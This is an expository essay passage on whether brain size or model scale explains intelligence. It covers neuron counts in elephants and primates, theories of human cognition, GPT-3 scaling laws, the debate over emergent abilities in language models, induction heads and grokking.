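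Elephants have much larger brains than people, so they are a good test of whether the number of neurons explains intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant to count its neurons. The brain weighed 4.6 kilograms and had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, perhaps to handle signals from the trunk or very low-pitched calls. The cortex weighed twice as much as a human cortex but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

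The result fits the idea that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex alone. But Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that it depends on the number in the cortex and cerebellum combined, and by that measure the elephant should be far more intelligent than a person. The long-finned pilot whale is a difficult case for the cortex-only idea, because its neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, roughly twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel had suggested that even a very large whale brain might have fewer neurons than a gorilla's. Unless pilot whales have abilities that nobody has learned to test, the number of cortical neurons can't fully explain intelligence.

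Larger brains also do not simply contain more copies of the same piece. The number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex is about 123,000 in a squirrel monkey, 80,000 in a person and 11,000 in an elephant, which counts against the simplest version of Kurzweil's repeated module. Enlarging a brain by the primate rule also changes its long-distance wiring somewhat. In primates, the number of cortical neurons that send fibres into the white matter, the brain's long-range cabling, grows as the total number of cortical neurons to the power 0.84. A cortex with three times as many neurons therefore has only about 2.5 times as many that send these fibres, so their share falls by about 16%.

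### Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument from capacity

Neuron counts don't explain how a larger brain could produce new kinds of thought. The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi offered an explanation in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that evolution increased the brain's general information capacity, meaning how much information it can store and pass between its systems in a given time, and that people gained new abilities because they could then learn rules that other primates could not. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to one special ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds.

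Part of Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence comes from tasks with no obvious connection to language or social life. In one, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 200 trials, and six-year-olds fewer than 100. People are unlikely to have evolved a special ability to compare wooden objects, so Cantlon and Piantadosi infer a general difference in learning. But the children could talk, and the two psychologists attribute part of the human advantage to instruction.

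Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a gradual increase in memory can create a new ability. Someone who can remember only three items will never notice the repetition in ABAB, because neither AB nor ABA contains it. They tested this idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For "abbabbabb", the model can store "repeat abb three times" instead of nine letters. For sequences shorter than about four or five items, no rule was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. A small increase in memory can therefore make a whole class of patterns learnable. In a related result, computer scientists have proved that machines with more memory relative to the length of their input can solve problems that machines with less cannot.

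A comparison between a child and a bonobo suggests how this might affect language. Researchers taught both to use a keyboard of symbols from three months old. During nine months of testing, when both were about two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 meaningful units, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, and could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water". But he had trouble with requests that joined two objects, such as giving someone both peas and sweet potatoes. Cantlon and Piantadosi take this as a sign of limited memory, since he could clearly use word order.

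Memory alone doesn't clearly separate people from apes. In another experiment, chimpanzees practised for a year at remembering the positions of numerals flashed on a screen. With five numerals they performed within the human range, and with six they were right 65% of the time, compared with 80% for people. They could evidently hold more than the four items that ABAB requires. On a card-matching game, however, chimpanzees could keep track of fewer than four cards, while people could track twelve. Capacity seems to vary with the task, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that it is hard to measure directly. Until it can be measured independently, researchers could attribute almost any failure by an animal to too little capacity.

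### Relations between relations

*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) made the most ambitious argument that human and animal minds differ in kind. Darwin had written that they differ only in degree. Penn and his colleagues accepted that human brains evolved gradually from those of other animals, but argued that only people can reason about relations between relations. A young child understands, for example, that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. A nest and a doghouse look nothing alike, so the child has to compare the roles they play. According to Penn and his colleagues, the same ability underlies analogy, logic, reasoning about hidden causes and understanding what others believe.

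Many animals pass tests that seem to require comparing relations. In relational matching, an animal that sees a pair such as AA has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Baboons, pigeons and apes have all passed some version of this test. Penn and colleagues replied that an animal can pass without comparing relations, by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the first.

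An experiment by Fagot and colleagues in 2001 supports this explanation. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. The researchers then cut the sample to two icons. The people were hardly affected, but the baboons did well only when the icons were the same and fell to chance when they were different. This pattern fits entropy, a standard measure of variety. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and any number of identical icons has 0. To an animal judging variety, two different icons therefore look much more like "same" than sixteen do.

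Penn and colleagues can therefore answer some of the evidence that Cantlon and Piantadosi later cited for continuity, including crows that pass relational matching tests. If the tests can't detect relational reasoning, passing them doesn't show that an animal has any. But this answer also makes the claim of a sharp break harder to test. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, warned that Penn and colleagues might be dismissing animals' abilities too quickly. Bownds noted in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008) that most of the other published responses were hostile too.

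Some critics accepted that there was a gap but thought symbols helped to create it. Gentner and Christie (2008) argued that an inborn ability to grasp relations and a language that can express them strengthen each other. Chimpanzees do better at relational tasks after learning tokens for "same" and "different", and children under four often succeed only when an adult gives them a word for the relation. Ildefonso, a deaf man who learned his first language in his late twenties, could already plan, but reportedly gained abstract relational reasoning only with language. One case can't settle the question, but it counts against the claim by Penn and colleagues that the gap goes deeper than language or culture can explain.

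### Genes, wiring and cheaper neurons

A brain could have the expected number of neurons but be wired in a new way, and Herculano-Houzel's method would not detect it. Genes found only in people offer one way to look for such wiring differences. One of them, SRGAP2C, is a partial copy of an older gene. When researchers put it into mice, connections between cortical neurons matured more slowly and became more numerous. Other genetic evidence favours an increase in the number of neurons. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of a repeated protein segment drove this increase across monkeys, apes and people. Human-specific DNA could therefore have produced a new design, a larger version of the old one, or both.

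Researchers also dispute the proportions of the brain. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, takes up 22% of the grey matter in people and 15% in rhesus macaques, according to *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation*. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that its growth continues a trend that began in an ancestor humans share with other apes. Comparing people with macaques can't settle this, because macaques are monkeys, not apes. Other features once proposed as signs of a special design have not always proved distinctive. In 2005, *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* described large spindle-shaped neurons as unique to apes and humans, but whales have them too.

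Paul Werbos, a pioneer of backpropagation, and the imaging researcher David Wack made a broader case for design in *Beyond scaling* (2026). They divide vertebrate intelligence into rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whale and dolphin) levels, each with its own architecture for sending the feedback signals from which a brain learns. They write that "no lineage reached a higher level by adding more of the same". In their account, rodents learn only from their own experience, while primates can also learn by watching, helped by neurons that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Whales and dolphins have a differently layered cortex.

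The human level rests on a measurement of ion channels, the tiny pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane to produce electrical signals. Researchers examined one type of cortical neuron in ten mammal species, from shrews to humans. Across nine of the species, larger neurons had more channels in each patch of membrane, which kept the number per cubic millimetre of cortex constant. Human neurons had far fewer than this rule predicts. They should therefore use less energy, and Werbos and Wack suggest that the brain uses the saved energy for long-distance connections.

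The measurement is good evidence that, at the level of single cells, the human brain is not simply an enlarged monkey brain. The rest of the argument is more speculative. Werbos and Wack point out that the volume of human white matter is about 77% of that of grey matter, as evidence that the human brain devotes extra resources to connections. But they also report about 80% in whales and elephants, and white matter grows faster than grey matter across mammals, so we would expect a high ratio in any large brain. Rats are also better social learners than the rodent level allows, since they pick up food preferences from the smell of one another's breath. Because Werbos and Wack rank architectures but decline to rank thinking, their levels can't show that new wiring caused new kinds of thought.

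### What people learn from one another

Neither side can assume that the gap between human and ape achievements measures the gap between their brains. No single person invented calculus, metalworking and antibiotics. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human brilliance mainly to people sharing information in communities across generations. In 2003, Tomasello and Rakoczy imagined a child who somehow survived alone on a desert island, and expected the child's adult cognitive skills to differ little from those of other great apes.

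A modest improvement in learning could greatly increase what a society knows. Suppose each generation learns a fraction *p* of the skills its parents had and invents *k* new ones. The total number of skills, *S*, stops growing when the skills lost equal the skills gained, so (1 − *p*)*S* = *k* and *S* = *k*/(1 − *p*). If children learn 90% of their parents' skills, the total settles at 10*k*. If they learn 99%, it settles at 100*k*, so a 10% improvement in learning increases the total tenfold. This calculation ignores limits on what one person can remember, which people have eased by specialising and by writing things down.

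Human achievement has sometimes changed much faster than the human brain. People with modern anatomy have existed for about 200,000 years, but writing is only about 5,000 years old. Average scores on IQ tests rose by around 30 points during the twentieth century, far too quickly for the brain to have evolved substantially.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up among people don't become like human children. Cantlon and Piantadosi use this to argue that people must differ from apes as learners. They note that learning by watching is demanding because someone else sets the pace. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchins copied one or two steps of a puzzle-box solution, but only children aged three and four copied all three. Greater capacity may have allowed culture to start accumulating, which then produced much of the remaining difference between humans and apes.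 On this view, the initial difference between human and ape brains could have been quite small.

### From brains to machines

Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the success of large neural networks as support for their theory of the brain, so citing their theory as a reason to build larger networks is circular. The biological evidence has to be judged separately, and it supports a narrower conclusion than "more computing produces intelligence".

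Evolution enlarged a brain that already worked. The ancestors of humans could see, move, remember and learn from their companions, and each larger brain had to work well enough for the animal to survive. If primate brains scaled as rodent brains do, the same increase in neurons would have required a far heavier brain. The elephant has 251 billion neurons in its cerebellum but lacks human abilities. The evidence therefore favours enlarging a good design, but gives no reason to expect much from enlarging a bad one, such as a single-layer neural network.

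A good design need not copy the human brain. Crows have no neocortex, yet they match monkeys on several tests of reasoning. Evolution also enlarged the primate brain without anyone understanding how it worked, so enlarging a design doesn't require understanding it, although an engineer still has to find a design worth enlarging. If culture explains much of human achievement, the engineer also has to give the larger system something to learn from. Werbos and Wack draw this comparison and credit the abilities of language models largely to their training text.

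The amount of growth is another reason for caution. People have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, while AI developers have increased the computation used in training by factors of many thousands. Brains offer no precedent for growth on that scale. Human genes, wiring, childhood and culture also changed as the brain grew, and nobody can rerun evolution with size as the only difference. Researchers can come much closer to isolating the effect of size in neural networks by training the same architecture at several sizes on the same data.

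## Language models and the dispute over emergent abilities

OpenAI came close to running this experiment in 2020. It trained eight versions of the language model GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text each. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter for each token, training took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the smallest version and 3 × 10²³ for the largest, 1,400 times as much. The largest version could usually add three-digit numbers and the smallest could not, although both were trained on the same collection of text.

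### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

All the GPT models learn to predict the next token, and all are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer contains many attention heads. As the network processes a token, each head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from those with high weights. One head might pick out the previous word, and another the noun that a pronoun refers to. The network learns what each head should pick out during training, without programmers specifying it.

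The first GPT had about 100 million parameters and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. GPT-2 outperformed smaller versions of itself, which persuaded OpenAI to build much bigger models, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 as the same basic approach with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the text and the length of training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that GPT-3 also kept GPT-2's architecture, except for a change to the attention patterns.

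Before GPT-3, engineers who wanted a language model to do a new task usually trained it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, they could often put 10 to 100 examples in the prompt (the text given to the model) instead. If the prompt lists English words with their French translations and ends with an untranslated word, the model gives the French translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it does not change the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the largest GPT-3 got 64.3% of questions right when the prompt contained only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat models trained specially for the quiz. GPT-2 had shown a much weaker form of the same ability, answering 4% of a different set of questions correctly.

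In-context learning, the most useful new ability in the series, improved gradually as the models grew rather than appearing at one particular size. Brown and colleagues averaged accuracy across 42 tests and found that it rose steadily with the number of parameters, and faster when the prompt included examples. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training.

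### Scaling laws

The loss of these models falls even more regularly than their test scores rise. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a simple curve as parameters, data or compute increase. Some of the trends held while the quantity grew more than ten-million-fold. The depth and width of the network made little difference within a wide range. Researchers now usually write the curve as

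L = a + b/C^k

L is the loss on text that the model has not trained on, and C is the compute used in training. The constant *a* is a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Nobody can predict text perfectly, because many different words could follow a phrase like "She ordered a". *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains that this floor is the entropy of natural text. The constant *b* sets how far above the floor a model is at a given amount of compute, and the exponent *k* sets how quickly extra compute closes the gap.

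A fuller version of the law has one term that shrinks as parameters increase and another that shrinks as training text increases. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that the exponents in both terms were roughly one third. Eight times as many parameters would then halve the first term, because the cube root of 8 is 2, and eight times as much text would halve the second. Compute scales with parameters multiplied by text, so halving both terms, and so the gap, takes 64 times as much compute. Halving the gap again takes another factor of 64, or 4,096 times the original compute.

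These curves are fits to data, and no theory guarantees that they will continue. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal. Finding them also depends on careful engineering. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the size of each training step. They could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Poor settings may also explain some of the early disagreements. Kaplan's group concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than text, whereas Hoffmann's found that both should grow at the same rate. Because of Kaplan's conclusion, GPT-3 and other early models had too little training text for their size.

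Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used a scaling law to predict the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and the prediction was accurate (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. These predictions were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

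GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, up from 213 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The score rose by only 40%, but this moved it from about the bottom tenth of human candidates to the top tenth. On one school mathematics contest, however, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, below GPT-3.5's 36. GPT-4 is weaker evidence about the effects of scale than GPT-3, because OpenAI did not disclose its size, its training text or the compute it used. OpenAI also trained it further on people's judgements of its answers, though this made little difference to its results on multiple-choice exams.

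### The abilities that Wei and colleagues listed

A smooth fall in loss does not show which tasks a model will be able to do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases in which small models scored no better than chance and large ones scored well above it. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models' results. On their graphs, scores stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

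| Task | Models | Parameters when scores left chance | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Maths word problems, with the steps written out | LaMDA (Google) | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
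| Questions that invite common false beliefs | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last task in the table bears directly on whether scale can substitute for a change in design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this task. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that could use the words on both sides of a given word. Google instead trained a larger model, PaLM, which also processed text only from left to right and succeeded at the task.

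The number of parameters is not the only thing that matters. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with nearly three times as many, did not. Wei and colleagues thought that better training text and some details of PaLM's architecture might explain this. Researchers also found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only if it had about 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. The table therefore lists the sizes at which particular models first succeeded, and a better-trained model might succeed at a smaller size.

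### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. This is 0.001 at *p* = 0.5, 0.11 at 0.8, 0.35 at 0.9 and 0.90 at 0.99. A model that improves steadily at choosing tokens will therefore seem to lack the ability for a long time and then acquire it quickly.

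Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test, and a graph will then show its ability as zero.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-3's results on three-digit addition. The version with about 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. If every answer had three digits and the model produced each one independently, these scores would mean that it got 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. The last increase is the biggest, but it follows a thirteenfold increase in parameters, while the first follows only a doubling, so accuracy per digit does not rise suddenly.

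Schaeffer and his co-authors tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing marking, scores jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers showed steady improvement. They then returned to all-or-nothing marking but added many more test questions, and even the smallest model scored better than chance.

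They also examined the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the cases used one of two measures. One required the answer to match a set text exactly. The other applied to multiple-choice questions and gave a mark only if the model gave the correct option a higher probability than any other. Under the second measure, a model that raises the correct option from 10% to 34% still scores zero if another option has 35%, but it gets full marks at 36%. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some of these multiple-choice tests, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on the probabilities themselves.

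The three researchers also created jumps on purpose. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures improve smoothly as they grow. When the researchers counted only pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild pictures suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported cases of emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but they did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), predicting that if machines reach general intelligence, "we should be able to see it coming". His experiments do not support so broad a forecast. They show that a researcher who already has each model's answers can often choose a measure that rises smoothly, but a forecaster needs to know in advance which measure will matter and how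 it will change.

### Abilities that people can use

Wei and colleagues had themselves raised the problem of all-or-nothing marking. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed near chance. This agrees with Schaeffer's account, in which all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual improvement, but it does not make the final ability less real, since a bank account number with only nine of its ten digits correct is useless. In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the mirage argument did not fully refute emergence.

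The same arithmetic applies to long pieces of work. If a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs. At 99.9% it will finish 90%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step can turn an unreliable assistant into a useful one. The jump appears only when we measure completed jobs instead of single steps, but completed jobs are what the user needs. A user can therefore gain a new ability suddenly even though the model has improved gradually.

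*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews another objection, that the listed abilities all result from in-context learning. On this view, larger models have become better at using the examples in a prompt, rather than acquiring arithmetic and translation separately. This would reduce the number of new abilities, but in-context learning would still be one of them, and GPT-3 was much better at it than GPT-2.

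### Thresholds of loss

Comparing models by their loss instead of their size poses a stronger challenge to the mirage argument. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of questions, whatever their size. In principle, then, a small model with more training can match a larger one. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which was not part of their experiment, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute because it trained on more text and better-filtered text.

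On eight of the question sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and two versions of a set of maths problems, each in a different language. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 11%. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens.

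Du's team then looked at the probability the models gave to the correct option on the two exams. This measure has no cutoff, yet it too stayed flat until loss reached the threshold. The Brier score had started improving earlier, as expected from Schaeffer's argument, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. For a question with four options, the score is the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always puts 100% on a random option averages 1.5. If it learns only to put 25% on each option, it gets 0.75, although it still can't tell which one is right. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a small model has begun to acquire the ability.

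Scores rose gradually, rather than jumping, once models passed the threshold that Du and colleagues found. But the threshold still limits prediction, because someone who had only models that had not reached it would see flat results and have no reason to expect improvement. Lourie and colleagues point to earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. They add that better measures remove only some of the irregularity.

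### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size. A number called a seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the model's starting parameters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between.

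As the networks grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A laboratory that trained only one network of each size could easily have seen a sharp jump or none, depending on its random seeds. To check that the scoring had not created the two groups of runs, the researchers measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which has no cutoff, and still found two groups.

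There was also a real minimum size. Networks with a single layer never learned to do the longer sums, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared suddenly once networks had three layers, but at first only a minority of runs succeeded. The size at which most runs succeed can therefore be much larger than the size at which success becomes possible, and a graph with one run per size can't distinguish the two.

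Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times was impractical, so Zhao and colleagues took already trained models, randomised their last layers and retrained them on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Among 80 retrained versions of a model with 500 million parameters, one group scored near zero and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. The versions that scored near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model three times as large, retrained on the same text, consistently scored at least 25%. Some of the sudden improvement on such tests may therefore come from learning the answer format.

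An experiment on English grammar gives clearer evidence that training runs can differ in what the network learns. Turning "My unicorn that doesn't sleep does move" into a question requires moving "does", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A simpler but wrong rule is to move the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. Networks with three layers applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The larger networks were more systematic, but their size did not guarantee that they would learn the correct rule.

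### What changes inside the model

The best evidence from 2026 connects these jumps to changes in attention. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Pythia is a public family of models with copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. After seeing 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should predict 9.

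In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart. The answer is a single token and the measure is its probability, so neither multiplying over many tokens nor applying a cutoff could have produced the jump. The jump's timing varied from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

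At the same moment, some attention heads changed. Before the jump, they spread their weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy. This combination is related to the "induction heads" that researchers had found in other small transformers. To test whether these changes caused the improvement, the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump on the model from just before it. This produced most of the improvement. They found similar results for three other tasks, including working out which person in a sentence receives something.

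The experiment shows how abrupt learning can coexist with a smooth scaling law. Overall loss is an average over many kinds of text, so if a model learns thousands of skills at different moments, each one can arrive suddenly while the average falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues had proposed an explanation of this kind in 2023. Because the experiment used small models and simple tasks, it does not show that a larger model gains legal reasoning or programming in the same way.

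The same research suggests that engineers can sometimes replace scale with a better design. Baherwani and colleagues gave small transformers an artificial problem in which each output depended on three of 16 binary digits, and the network had to discover which three. When they nudged its attention towards the right digits, it learned almost at once. A different architecture, which mixes information between positions without attention heads, learned the pattern about ten times as efficiently as a transformer, though they tested it on only one artificial problem. Neither improvement required measurements of the brain.

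### Capability and intelligence

In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues raised a different objection, arguing that language models had shown, at best, emergent capability, and that emergent intelligence would require more. Their example of intelligence is the way physicists use the inverse square law. The idea that a force or signal weakens with the square of the distance applies, with small changes, to gravity, electric charge and sound, so someone who understands it can explain many things with little extra effort. By contrast, a system does "more with more" if it handles each new problem by adding another specialised mechanism.

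They also rejected the usual focus on jumps. The flow of a liquid emerges from the motion of its molecules because a few quantities, such as pressure and mass, are enough to describe it. No abrupt change is needed. By this standard, a rise in test scores can't establish emergence in a language model, whether the rise is smooth or sudden. The attention heads in the Pythia models are closer to the evidence Krakauer and his co-authors want, because a short description, "find the earlier match and copy what followed", explains what many parameters do together.

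Their distinction is useful but hard to apply from a model's output alone. Their example of someone who thinks by analogy was a gifted mathematician, who is usually poor at calculating. Language models have since solved open mathematical problems, so they can now do some of that person's most demanding work. Researchers would have to find out how the models reach their proofs to tell whether they use a few general ideas or a vast collection of special methods.

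### What grew and what changed

Language models strongly support the claim that scale can produce new abilities. GPT-3 is the best example because its versions shared a design and a collection of training text, so extra text can't explain why the largest could do more. But smaller models with better training later showed that the benefit came from the whole training process, not from the number of parameters alone.

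The evidence for abrupt jumps is mixed. Many of the apparent jumps in ability as models grew came from strict scoring, small tests or single training runs. In some individual runs, a model does learn a skill suddenly, even by continuous measures, but the chance that a run succeeds changes more gradually with model size. Researchers have also found new internal mechanisms, but so far the evidence described here links them to simple skills in small models, not to the most impressive abilities of large ones.

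OpenAI achieved this growth with hardly any knowledge of the brain, by enlarging a design that engineers had developed for processing language. Nobody had to discover how people add numbers or translate sentences before GPT-3 could do both. But its training text included many sums and translations written by people, so the experiment could not show whether a machine would acquire such abilities without human examples.

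## Sudden changes found inside small networks

The attention heads that learned to copy in the Pythia models resemble induction heads, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic had already analyzed in smaller transformers. Induction heads were one of the first cases in which anyone traced a network's sudden improvement to particular parts.

### Copying from earlier in the text

Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A and must predict the next one. B followed A last time, so B is a good guess. A transformer can make this guess with two attention heads in different layers. The first head adds information to each position about the token just before it, so B's position now records that A came before. The second head, called the induction head, compares the current token, A, with these records. It finds a match at B's position, puts most of its attention weight there and raises the probability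 of B. The procedure is the same whatever A and B are, so it works even on random tokens.

It normally needs two layers. A single head scores an earlier token using only that token and the current one, so the score for B can't reflect that A came before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers with one to 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. To measure learning from context, they compared each model's loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th, which should be easier to predict. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period as the rise.

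The models' predictions changed in the way the mechanism implies. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and learning from context could have appeared together because of a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They switched off heads in the small models, one at a time, and found that induction heads were responsible for almost all the learning from context in models built only from attention layers. They then made a small change to the architecture so that a single head could take account of the preceding token. One-layer models, which had not learned much from context even with longer training, now did so, and two-layer models began to do so sooner.

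The evidence is weaker for the largest models. Olsson and her co-authors did not switch off heads in these, and had only about 15 saved copies of each from training. Another mechanism that needs two layers might have formed at the same time. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found induction heads that did more than copy. One also helped translate an earlier English sentence by attending to the word to be translated next. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, some induction heads later turn into a different type of head, which contributes more to learning tasks from examples in a prompt. Induction heads alone therefore don't explain what GPT-3 could do.

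How abruptly the mechanism forms depends partly on the network's design. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how a one-layer network learns to copy as its training data increases. With the usual form of attention, the copying pattern appears suddenly. With a simplified form called linear attention, the network goes through a milder transition and then improves smoothly. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many heads developed gradually and only their combined effect changed sharply.

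### Correct answers long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported a much longer delay between learning examples and learning a rule. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. One network learned division with the numbers 0 to 96 by training on half of all possible problems. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols did not indicate that 5 comes after 4.

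The network trained on half the problems and answered nearly all of them correctly in under 1,000 steps. It had memorised them, because it showed very little sign of solving the other half until about step 100,000. It came close to a perfect score on that half only after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking.

Grokking is a cleaner test of extra compute than GPT-3 was. The network kept the same 400,000 or so parameters and saw no new examples, so neither a bigger model nor more data can explain the new ability. Extra compute could even replace some data. On a task about rearranging five objects, networks that trained on 25% to 30% of the problems needed 40% to 50% more steps for each further 1% of the data removed. But extra compute did not always help. On the complicated formula *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks only memorised the answers they were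 given within the 100,000 steps allowed, even when they were given 95% of them.

### How a network adds by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what had replaced the memorised answers. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They examined its parameters and found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles.

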